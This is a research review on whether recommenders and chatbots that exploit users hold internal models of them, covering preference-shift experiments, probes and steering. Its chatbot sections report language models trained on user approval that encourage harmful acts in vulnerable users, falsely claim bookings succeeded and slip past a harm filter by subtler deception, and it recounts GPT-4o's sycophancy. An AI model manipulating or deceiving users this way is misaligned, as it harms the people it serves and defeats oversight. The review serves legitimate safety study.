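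The policy also followed the same three phases with four kinds of user who were absent from its training. These users presumably produce counts that the table already covers, so the result need not mean that the policy learned anything more general than a table. The number of opposing articles shown so far stands in for how polarized the user has become, so one could argue for a dynamics model, as with recency in Warlop's film recommender. Here, however, the program does not compute the next state.

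### Estimating and penalizing induced preference shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) build an explicit human model in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* to detect unwanted influence before a recommender goes live. They train a neural network to estimate each user's next preferences from records of what earlier recommenders showed and what users chose. No one can observe preferences directly, so the designers must assume a rule that links them to choices. They then run the network forward with a new recommender. At each step, it estimates the user's preferences, simulates a choice and adds that choice to the history. The network is a full dynamics model, so it can simulate responses to recommendations that nobody has yet made.

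A shift in preferences is not necessarily harmful, so Carroll and colleagues need a standard of comparison. They use both the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, which they treat as an approximation to natural change. They judge the items a user chose by each standard, and the penalized version of training adds both results to the reward.

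The test of the method uses simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. Users choose less randomly in some parts of the circle, and a recommender can get more engagement there. The scores below are totals, averaged over 1,000 sessions, for policies that trained with direct access to the simulated users.

| How the chosen items are valued | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
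|---|---|---|---|
| By the user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By the user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon policy gets the most engagement, but its recommendations have almost no value when judged by users' initial preferences. The myopic policy shifts users similarly but less strongly. The penalty largely prevents the shift. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but a fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is almost 30 percent, and few companies would willingly accept that.

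The penalty also worked when the recommender trained on the learned human model. That model ranked the policies correctly but underestimated the damage. It estimated the value of the unpenalized policy's recommendations under users' initial preferences at 1.28, when the true value was −0.08. Nobody could measure that error directly with real users, because their true preferences are unavailable.

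In this experiment, an explicit dynamics model helps prevent the shift, but the scores do not show whether the policy that causes the shift contains such a model. The policy is a neural network that might have formed a dynamics model during training, or it might only associate certain histories with high future engagement. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which long-horizon training would shift preferences. They note that no one has yet measured how much manipulative influence recommenders have on preferences in practice.

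### Chatbots that treat vulnerable users differently

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users in four settings. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained chatbot. Another language model played the users and rated replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot toward the first group and away from the second, and collected new conversations.

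| Setting | Simulated user | What the chatbot learned | What its reply must depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Feels drawn to something harmful, such as drinking or theft, and rewards encouragement | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice | What the user wants to do |
| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket but cannot see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, ignore the failure or cast doubt on the trip | The failed booking, which is not a fact about the user |
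| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, and has a good experience after doing so | To leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead | Which replies lead to high ratings later |
| Political questions | Reveals an opinion in a question | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion | The opinion in the question |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after such training. In action advice, the chatbot gets higher ratings by changing what the user does, so this setting comes closest to requiring a dynamics model. But as with the true-crime videos, training can produce the behavior without one, simply by favoring replies that precede high ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the design are unrealistic, especially the booking tool that always fails and the harmful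 actions that lead to better ratings.

Realistically, not every therapy user would reward harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues divided these users into two groups. "Gameable" users reward it, and the chatbot receives notes suggesting that they are gullible or depend too much on its advice. The other users do not reward it, and their notes suggest that they make their own decisions. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice.

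Suppose, for illustration, that encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. With 2% of users gameable, encouraging everyone changes the average rating by $0.02\times3-0.98\times3=-2.88$, while encouraging only the gameable users raises it by 0.06. A chatbot that could not tell the groups apart would do best never to encourage anyone. Since the trained chatbot encouraged one group and not the other, it must have some internal variable that differs between them.

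The training procedure may also give rare users disproportionate influence. If satisfied gameable users give the highest ratings, their conversations could make up nearly a third of the top-rated sixteenth, even though only 2 percent of users are gameable.

It is less certain whether that variable represents vulnerability. Williams and colleagues show the same chatbot giving harmful advice in one case and sound advice in another, when the cases differ only in the character traits in the notes. But those traits are written in the notes, so the chatbot only has to read them. The targeting persisted when the notes did not describe the gameable users as gullible, and Williams and colleagues say that the exact difference between the groups does not matter. This makes the result more robust but weakens the claim that the chatbot has a concept of gullibility. The variable may track whatever cue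 predicts approval of harmful advice.

The chatbot probably learned to read such cues during its earlier training on text. The feedback then taught it to respond to them with harmful encouragement, which it had almost never offered therapy users before. When the researchers had a chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user and was sometimes openly willing to manipulate. They warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

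Targeting did not require a long horizon either. Therapy conversations lasted only one reply, so the training was myopic. Training on conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and did not significantly increase harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve.

The researchers tried two remedies. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training, which made up as much as 75 percent of the data in some runs. In therapy conversations, this did little to reduce the chatbot's harmful behavior toward the users it targeted, but it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests for flattery and toxicity. Those tests were poor at detecting the problem in any case. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original.

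In an alternative approach, a second language model removed harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in booking assistance the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead used deception to talk users out of booking at all, for example by questioning whether the weather was right for a trip to New York. The filter had trouble recognizing this as harmful, and a user would too.

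### Evidence from real users

The experiments so far use simulated users or, in the prisoner's dilemma, no users at all. The best-known case with real people is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

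The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. User approval therefore favored the flattering model both in training and in the A/B test. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the matter, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might reduce flattery that people later regret, but optimizing for long-term satisfaction also rewards changes in the users themselves, as in the true-crime example.

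The episode shows that optimizing for real users' approval can go wrong in the direction the simulations predicted, but it does not isolate the cause because OpenAI made several changes at once. The behavior also does not require much of a human model. To flatter and agree with users, a chatbot needs only the general pattern that people tend to like praise and the opinion a user has expressed in the current conversation. OpenAI mentions that the chatbot's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse, which could mean it used information about individuals, but the company had no evidence that memory did this in general. Neither statement describes the model singling out vulnerable users, so the evidence for targeting still comes from simulations.

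*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes an experiment with real users of a chatbot, who could leave a "Love" reaction on its messages. The researchers trained a reward model to predict this reaction, then trained two versions of the chatbot with different weights on its predictions. They randomly assigned users to one of these versions or to a baseline. The version with the moderate weight received 9.7 percent more Love reactions than the baseline, and the one with the larger weight received 28 percent more. The version with the larger weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily, probably because people tend to leave a Love reaction when they say goodbye, and a chatbot can collect more of them by saying goodbye first. To do this, the chatbot would need only a statistic about how people respond, and it could use the same one for every user.

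## What exploitative behavior alone can show

The chatbot that ends conversations early may be relying on a single statistic about goodbyes, but a behaviorist would consider that irrelevant. Behaviorism, in the philosophy of mind, is the view that having a mental state depends on what a system does or would do, regardless of how it works inside. On this view, an optimized policy that reliably exploits human weaknesses knows human psychology in the only sense that matters. People already judge each other this way. They don't examine a con artist's brain before accepting that he understands his victims.

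### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers the best defense of this criterion. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) concerns systems whose behavior people can explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to them, a strategy he calls the *intentional stance*. Someone playing against a chess program could in principle predict its next move from the physics of the chip (the physical stance) or from how its programmers designed it to work (the design stance). In practice it is far easier to assume that the program wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a good move.

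Dennett argues in *True Believers* that beliefs are real patterns in behavior, not just a convenient fiction, but that only someone who uses the intentional stance can see them. His position combines parts of the view that having a belief is an objective internal matter, like having a virus, with parts of the opposing view that it is a matter of interpretation, like having style. In a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, a Martian predicts human affairs by charting physical paths, while an Earthling predicts them from what people believe and want. To the Martian, who lacks the intentional stance, the Earthling's success would look like a miracle.

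The same reasoning applies to the simulated news recommender that made left-wing users more left-wing by showing them right-wing articles. Suppose an observer can best predict its choices by assuming that it wants clicks and believes that opposing articles harden people's views. On Dennett's account, the recommender then has that belief, and its memory need not contain a sentence stating it. An engineer who could read its table of expected clicks would predict its choices even better without mentioning beliefs. Dennett can answer that the pattern in those choices exists whether or not the engineer needs it to predict them.

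### An adversary trained on a model of people

The strongest support for the behaviorist's case comes from an experiment with real people. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained programs, which they call *adversaries*, to steer people's choices in three simple tasks.

They first fitted a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, to records of people doing each task under ordinary conditions. The network learned to predict each person's next action from earlier actions and rewards, as in *Models that learn how humans learn* (Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019), which studied depressed patients and healthy controls. This network, the learner model, is both an explicit human model and a tiny dynamics model, needing only three to ten recurrent units for each task. They then froze the learner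 model and used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against it, because training on people directly would have taken too long. They tested the adversary on volunteers recruited online.

| Task | What the adversary controls | People behind the learner model | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | Which choices earn a reward | 484 | 157 | People chose the target square 70% of the time, against 50% for no preference |
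| Pressing a key at common signals but not at rare ones | When the rare signals appear | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors per person, against 9.5 with signals in random order |
| Investing money with a partner | How much the partner repays | 232 | 209 with a greedy partner, 155 with a fair one | The greedy partner earned more than one that repaid at random, and the fair one left a smaller gap in earnings |

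In the first task, the adversary has to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it can't simply reward people for choosing the target. In simulations, it rewards the target repeatedly at the start, until the person has settled on it. It then places the other square's rewards on turns when the person is unlikely to choose that square, so that the rewards go unnoticed. If a person tends to try the other square once, get nothing and go straight back to the target, the adversary puts a reward on the other square just after they have tried it.

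In each of the investment game's ten rounds, a person receives 20 units and can invest any part of them. The experimenter triples the investment, and the partner decides how much to repay. The greedy adversary, playing the partner, started with high repayments, then cut them sharply and repaid nothing in the last round. If early investments were very low, it sometimes repaid as much as 75 percent. A swindler builds trust like this, and taking the intentional stance is a good way to predict such behavior.

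The adversaries also depended on facts specific to people. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary for the two squares against Q-learning, the simple learning algorithm from the news recommender simulation. This adversary got the network fitted to Q-learning to choose the target 73.8 percent of the time, but the network fitted to people only 58.1 percent of the time. The adversary trained for people reached 76.4 percent against the network fitted to people and 55.2 percent against Q-learning, whereas a strategy that worked on any learner would have done about equally well against both.

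The effects are uneven. In the signal task, people made only about two more errors each over 350 trials, and the analysis excluded anyone who made 32 or more. Dezfouli and colleagues argue that the task is so minimal that any significant change is an achievement.

### Where the human model was

In the two-square and investment tasks, the learner model kept running during the tests. It received each person's choices and updated its internal state, which the adversary used to decide what to do next. The system that people faced therefore included an explicit human model, so its success gives little reason to look for a second, implicit one inside the adversary.

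In the signal task, by contrast, the adversary worked without the learner model. It received only the current trial number and how many signals of each kind it had already used, so it had no information about how a given person was responding. Its schedule placed more of the rare signals toward the end, when people are more likely to press the key by mistake, but did not bunch them together, which would probably have made people more careful.

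This adversary is a neural network with two layers of 256 units, but a table could produce the same schedules. With 350 trials and 35 rare signals, there are at most 350 × 36 = 12,600 combinations of trial number and number of signals used, and the table would need only one probability for each. The adversary only had to store what worked against the learner model's predictions of how people respond to signals.

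In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues studied how such adversaries affect people, apparently using data from the same two-square and signal tasks. They fitted networks with only four units, which are small enough to show where a person's preference would settle if the same event kept happening. This resting point is an *attractor* if nearby preferences move toward it. When the repeated event was choosing one of the squares and getting nothing, the resting point moved from −0.24 to 1.11 under the adversary. If these numbers are log-odds of choosing that square again, the probability rose from about 44 to 75 percent. Someone who would normally drift away from an unrewarding option would instead come to prefer it.

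One version of the abstract concludes that adversaries reshape the "entire attractor landscape" of human choice. In the other version, George and colleagues report that in the two-square task the attractors, or resting points, shifted after missing rewards but did not change significantly after rewards. The narrower claim is better supported. Even that shift may come partly from the fitting, because a network fitted to an unusual reward schedule can extrapolate differently even when people follow the same rule as before. In any case, the attractors belong to a model of the people, so they describe the adversary's effect on them. An adversary could have this effect whether or not it represents people internally.

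### Exploiting a weakness without a model of the victim

Exploitation can also succeed through behavior that nobody studying the victim would have planned. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained programs to beat simulated robots. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The runner had learned by playing against earlier versions of its opponent, and an ordinary blocker beat it 47 percent of the time.

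Gleave and colleagues trained a new blocker by model-free reinforcement learning, with less than 3 percent of the runner's training steps. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. The blocker won 86 percent of games. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 percent. The strangeness of the blocker's behavior does not alone explain the result, because blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 percent.

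The mathematics of the training shows how little the blocker has to treat the runner as an opponent. Let $T$ be the rule that gives the next state $s'$ of the game from the current state $s$, the blocker's action $a_\alpha$ and the runner's action $a_\nu$. The runner's policy $\pi_\nu$ is fixed, so the blocker faces a new rule:

$$T_\alpha(s'\mid s,a_\alpha)=\sum_{a_\nu}\pi_\nu(a_\nu\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a_\alpha,a_\nu)$$

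Training treats the runner's decisions as part of the environment, along with gravity and friction. It can find a posture that makes the runner fall without distinguishing the runner from the floor. A model-free recommender's training also treats its users as part of what happens after each recommendation.

The blocker's success was also narrow. After the researchers trained the runner further against this blocker, the blocker's win rate fell to about 10 percent. To beat the retrained runner, they had to train another blocker, which won by lying in the way and tripping the runner. A blocker with a good model of the runner might have found the new weakness itself.

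The runner is not a person, but people can also be influenced by methods that nobody fitted to them. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* describes tiny image changes designed to make neural networks misclassify pictures. The changes had a small effect on people, who in one experiment chose the answer the changes favored 52 percent of the time, when chance would be 50. A neural network under a comparable attack chose it 85.3 percent of the time. One could reply that an image classifier is a rough model of human vision because it learned from pictures that people had labeled, but the behaviorist can't use that reply without appealing to what is inside the system.

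A common cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest. The chick hatches blind, pushes the host's eggs out and begs so rapidly that it sounds like a whole brood, so the host keeps feeding it. This behavior closely fits the host's psychology, but the chick did not learn about hosts before it hatched. It inherited the behavior from ancestors that left more offspring than other cuckoos because they begged in ways that got them fed.

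### Whether the knowledge belongs to the process or its product

Dennett calls the reason behind the chick's behavior a *free-floating rationale*, a reason that explains why a behavior exists although the animal need not represent it. Natural selection favored pushing out the eggs because it leaves more food for the chick, though no one had thought of that reason. Dennett's intentional stance supports the criterion, but he also provides the standard reply to it. Exploitative behavior may show that a selection process responded to facts about the victim, while the product of that process only does what worked.

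Reinforcement learning from people's reactions resembles natural selection in this respect. In Krueger and colleagues' experiment, the outer loop copied cooperative programs and so exploited delayed effects that none of the programs modeled. The signal-task adversary is somewhat different, because its training included a learner model that represented people. The reason for the adversary's schedule was in that model, which the researchers then left out, so it was never entirely free-floating.

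The reply is too strong if it means that the product contains no information about people. The adversary trained for people and the one trained for Q-learning behave differently because of what each was trained on. Someone who studied the signal schedule could work out that people get careless toward the end. But the schedule does not let the adversary use this information for anything else. If its designers wanted people to make *fewer* errors, they would have to retrain it.

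In the investment task, Dezfouli and colleagues used the same learner model of investors, without refitting it, to train both the greedy partner and the fair one. The greedy partner's policy would have been little help in building the fair one, because it records which repayments bring in the most money and does not predict what investors would do after other repayments. The ability to use information about people for several goals is a better sign of a human model than success at one kind of exploitation.

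### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block developed the best-known counterexample to behaviorism before any of these experiments. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he attacks the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He imagines programmers who write down every conversation that two people could type in an hour, provided one side's contributions make sense. To keep that side's answers consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

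Block imagines a simple machine that stores sensible conversations. When someone types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person's reply, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. It would respond sensibly to anything, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because all the intelligence in its answers came from the programmers. He compares it with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other, so that the great skill in his games is theirs.

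Nobody could build Block's machine. By his rough estimate, an hour of conversation allows some $10^{1500}$ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a definition of intelligence has to cover every possible machine, however impractical. That reply is fair when the question is how to define intelligence, but weaker when the question is what real systems contain. The signal-task adversary fits in a table, but a table for the two-square task would need about $6\times10^{29}$ entries for the last turn alone, one for every possible series of 99 choices. A program that handles so many histories must use some shorter method. Block could point out that a behaviorist who argues this way is no longer judging by behavior, since the size of a program is a fact about its insides.

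Philosophers have also disputed the argument itself. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, rather than its inner processes, reveals that it lacks intelligence. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, imagines that cognitive scientists write a program that models a human mind. An automatic procedure could then convert that program into a table with the same answers, without programmers thinking them up. McDermott argues that the table would be an optimized version of the program, so anyone who grants the program mental states should grant them to the table too.

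### Three policies with the same behavior

A smaller example shows why this matters for human models. Suppose a betting app can send users free bets, which cost the company \$1 each. A user who doesn't quit will lose another \$5 to the company on average. Three policies send free bets to exactly the same users on the same days.

| Policy | What it stores | How it decides | What it contains about people |
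|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Four rows, one for each pattern of playing or not playing over the last two days | Looks up the row | Nothing beyond the match between patterns and actions |
| Reactive rule | The number of days since the user last played | Sends a free bet once the number reaches two | A counter that may stand in for fading interest |
| Planner | The chance that a user will quit, with and without a free bet | Compares expected profits | A dynamics model |

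The planner predicts that 10 percent of users who played on either of the last two days will quit, as will 40 percent of those who didn't. A free bet reduces both figures to 5 percent. For the first group, a free bet gains $5\times(0.10-0.05)=0.25$ dollars, which is less than it costs, so the planner doesn't send one. For the second group, it gains $5\times(0.40-0.05)=1.75$ dollars, so the planner sends one. The table and the rule send free bets to the same users without using any of these numbers.

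The intentional stance fits all three policies equally well. Anyone who treats the app as wanting the user's money and believing that two idle days are a warning sign will predict every free bet. Watching more users will not help tell the policies apart, because they respond identically to every possible record of play. They also have the same effect on users, drawing them back to gambling just when they might have stopped.

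The planner stops sending free bets when the cost of each rises to \$2, because \$1.75 no longer covers it, but the table and the rule keep sending them. A behaviorist can accept this and still count what a system *would* do at other prices as part of its behavior. McDermott could add that a table with a row for every price would match the planner again. But anyone who gives either reply concedes that the free bets people actually receive, however well timed, cannot show which policy is sending them. To find out, an investigator would have to change the situation, as later tests on new people and circumstances do, or look inside the system for the planner's predictions.

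## What probes and interventions can show

An engineer could find the planner's predictions in the betting app by reading its code, because a programmer wrote and labeled them, but a trained network's activations have no labels. Researchers therefore use probes to search those activations for information about people, and interventions to test whether that information affects what the network does. Much of this work concerns a chatbot's *user model*, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines as the set of inferences a language model makes about its user during a conversation. An inference about the user's age or education would be a trait representation.

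### Reading a user's age from activations

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such inferences in Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta. They could not find suitable real conversations labeled with users' demographic details, so they had two language models write 13,900 conversations, each with an imagined user of a given age group, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. After each conversation they added the words "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, and recorded Llama's activations at the last word, which are 5,120 numbers in each layer.

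A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. If $x$ is the list of activations and $\theta$ the list of weights, then

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta^{\top}x}}$$

If a probe reads just two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, the weighted sum is 2.5 and the probability is about 0.92. Training adjusts the probe's weights until the probabilities fit the labels, and leaves the network unchanged. Chen and colleagues trained a probe for each category, such as adolescents against all other ages, on 80 percent of the conversations and tested it on the rest. In the best layer, these *reading probes* were right 98 percent of the time about age, 94 percent about gender, 96 percent about education and 97 percent about socioeconomic status.

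Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes on the activations at the end of the user's last message, without the added words. They called these control probes because they used them to control the chatbot's answers. *Steering probes* is a clearer name here, since control tasks are something else. These probes were slightly less accurate than the first set, at between 91 and 96 percent.

Scores like these can mislead because the probe may have learned to compute the answer itself, the conversation may already reveal the answer, or the network may never use the information the probe finds.

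### When the probe does the work

If a network's activations preserve everything in its input, a flexible enough probe can learn any task that the input makes possible. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure this. They studied ELMo, an older language model, using probes that labeled each word as one of 45 parts of speech. For a *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. These labels are unrelated to English, so a probe can do well only by memorizing each word's label. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

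A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real labels and 71.2 percent on the random ones, giving it a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's slightly higher score on the real labels was much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could learn almost any labels.

Selectivity is only a rough guide. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unlike language, where "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in the next. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a network with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the network as well as the probe.

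A control task also has to test for the specific shortcut a probe might use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) could have scored well just by detecting an activation's position, so one of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. For Chen's probes, the likely shortcut is the topic of conversation. A suitable control would assign a random age group to each of the 171 topics in the age conversations and measure how well a probe learned those assignments.

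Chen and colleagues used linear probes and tested them on new conversations, so memorization is not the main worry. Even a highly selective probe could be picking up words that any reader of the conversation would notice, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to mean that a representation genuinely encodes a property.

### When the wording gives the answer away

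Chen and colleagues instructed the language models to make each conversation reflect the user's attribute, and some of the education instructions suggested mentioning a diploma or degree. If an imagined user talks about grandchildren and retirement, a program that only counts words can predict the user's age group.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, built a program that uses the single words, word pairs and short strings of letters in each conversation, and contains no language model. Its accuracy is the *floor*, the score achievable from the wording alone.

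| Attribute | Floor from wording | Reading probe | Steering probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Garg pairs the floor with a *ceiling*, the best score that anyone could reach from the full input. The gap between them is the *headroom*. A probe's normalized score is the share of the headroom that it recovers:

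$$U=\frac{A_{\text{probe}}-A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}}-A_{\text{floor}}}$$

Nobody knows the true ceiling for these conversations, so Garg sets it to 1. For gender, the formula gives $(0.94-0.92)/(1-0.92)=0.25$, and Garg reports 0.27 from unrounded figures. This result is unreliable because the gap between the floor and the ceiling is so small. The probe beats the floor on gender by only about ten conversations in a test set of 480, and all four reading probes score within the margin of error of the floor. For education, the probe scores below the floor, which gives a normalized score of −0.24.

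Other published probes do better by this standard. Researchers trained probes to read the coordinates of places around the world from Llama-2, and Garg found that the spelling of the places' names explained 61 percent of the variation in those coordinates. The probes explained 88 percent in the smallest model and 91 percent in the largest. The networks clearly contributed information that the spelling did not, since the probes accounted for 70 to 77 percent of the variation that spelling left unexplained.

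Chen and colleagues anticipated the worry that their probes were simply picking up the raw text. They took the probes' greater accuracy in deeper layers as a sign that this was not the case. For the reading probes, this is weak evidence, because the last word of the added sentence is the same in every conversation, so its activations contain nothing about the user before the first layer. Accuracy would have to rise as the network brought in information from the conversation, even if that information were only a few telltale words.

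Garg concludes only that the scores fail to establish a user model, not that the chatbot lacks one. A chatbot with an excellent user model would also score about 98 percent on conversations that make the user's age obvious. A better test would use conversations whose wording does not reveal the attribute, or at least wording that differs between training and testing. When Garg trained the word-based program on one language model's conversations and tested it on the other's, its accuracy fell to 88 percent for age, 76 percent for gender and 90 percent for socioeconomic status, because it had partly learned the writing style of the model that produced the text.

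Chen and colleagues had already tried a larger change of wording by applying their gender probes, without retraining, to five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users. The reading probe was right 85 percent of the time, averaged over men and women. Garg did not calculate a floor for this test, but the word-based program would probably do worse, given how much accuracy it lost between two language models. This is the best evidence from the probes in Chen's favor. However, the reading probe is applied after a sentence that prompts the network to name the user's gender. The steering probe, which reads the activations just before the chatbot would normally reply, was right only 70 percent of the time. The network can apparently infer gender from a stranger's comments when the text prompts it to, but it may not do so in every conversation.

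### What steering adds

Even a probe that scored far above the floor would not show that the network uses the information. To test whether it does, Chen and colleagues took a probe's weights as a direction $\hat v$ and changed the activations $x$ to $x+N\hat v$ in ten layers, where $N$ sets the strength. For each attribute, they asked the chatbot 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, steered toward contrasting groups, and had GPT-4 match the answers to the groups.

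With the steering probes, GPT-4 matched the answers correctly for 100 percent of the age and education questions, 97 percent of those on socioeconomic status and 93 percent of those on gender. Guessing would give 50 percent. In one case, the chatbot had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers steered it toward low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

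Garg's word-based program can match the probes' accuracy, but it does not identify which activations to change. The steering result shows that one direction affects answers about many subjects, roughly as a change of user would. A trait representation should have this effect, and no probe score can show it. The reading probes were more accurate but steered less well, with success rates between 80 and 93 percent, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much its direction affects the network's answers.

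Strong steering can add information that the network would not have produced itself. Chen's success rates also lack a comparison with steering in a random direction. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They compressed the activations from a conversation into 128 numbers, training the compression so that a copy of the model that had not seen the conversation would give the same answers about the user once it received those numbers.

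In Llama 3.1 8B, changing these numbers switched 78 percent of the model's answers about the user. Equally large changes switched 21 percent when Holmov and colleagues changed the original activations directly, and 13 percent when the direction was random. Their changes also affected whether a model refused harmful requests. But an average of 37 percent of the answers about other attributes switched too, so the changes were not specific to one attribute. They had also trained the compression to influence the model's answers about the user. Its success therefore shows that information about a user can be written into the network, but not that the network normally stores it in that form.

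Researchers might instead delete a direction and see whether the behavior disappears. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction does not test whether a network needs the information encoded there. The same information may remain in other directions, where a new probe can find it. This is also a problem for attempts to remove personal attributes from recommenders' vectors.

### Stereotyped cues

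Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) point out in *Reading Between the Prompts* that a user's attribute appears mostly through stereotypes in Chen's conversations. They built 14,000 conversations from templates to separate what users say about themselves from what their interests suggest. The user begins with a plain greeting or states an attribute, such as being 16 years old, and then asks for advice over six rounds. Some questions mention neutral things, such as bread, while others mention things that fit a stereotype, such as beer for men or miso soup for Asian users. The researchers trained probes on three models from different developers, using only the opening statements and adding a category for "no information".

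Stereotyped interests changed the probes' predictions even when users had said nothing about themselves. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, the probe predicted "Asian" in 7.4 percent of neutral conversations and 98.8 percent of those with stereotypically Asian interests. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero to 24.6 percent. A word-based program trained on the opening statements would not learn to link miso soup with "Asian", so the link must come from the network, either through its activations or through earlier replies that mentioned Asian food.

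This result avoids the problem that Garg found, but the activations may represent the topic rather than the user. To test this, researchers could have the user ask about miso soup for a neighbor. If the probe still predicted "Asian", it would be responding to the topic.

The cues sometimes outweighed what users had said. When users stated one gender and then discussed interests associated with another, Llama's probe assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6 percent of cases. Asking the models would not have revealed this kind of inference. When asked directly about users who had not stated their group, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2 percent of conversations.

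Neplenbroek and colleagues then used the probes to steer the models. Steering toward the group users said they belonged to largely worked. Steering toward "no information" mostly did not, and the models' stories and recommendations mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. If the probes had found a variable that stores what the network infers about the user, setting it to "unknown" should have worked too. As steering strength increased, the answers broke down until they contained only the group's name. The probe directions may therefore represent the idea of a group, which makes the network write about it, at least as much as an estimate of who the user is.

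### Conversations with real people

Chen and colleagues also tested their dashboard, which displays the chatbot's inferences, with 19 volunteers. After six turns of conversation, it was right about age, gender and education 78 percent of the time. Always guessing a college-educated woman between 18 and 64 would have been right more than 80 percent of the time, because all the volunteers had college degrees, at least 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women.

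*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, with more than 34,000 conversations from two collections in which real chatbot users reported their own demographic details. The researchers trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B and scored them by macro F1, which gives small groups the same weight as large ones. In later layers, the probes mostly beat guessing, but their best scores were around 40 out of 100. With only two equally large groups to choose between, they reached around 70, compared with about 50 for guessing. The researchers also asked a larger model, Kimi K2.6, to name the users' attributes. It beat always choosing the largest group for only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency, although it might have done better with its reasoning mode switched on.

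Such low scores do not prove that the networks lack user models. In one collection, most participants started from a prepared question, such as a request for cafés in the Indian city of Pondicherry. Nobody could reliably infer a person's age from that, so even the best achievable score may be low.

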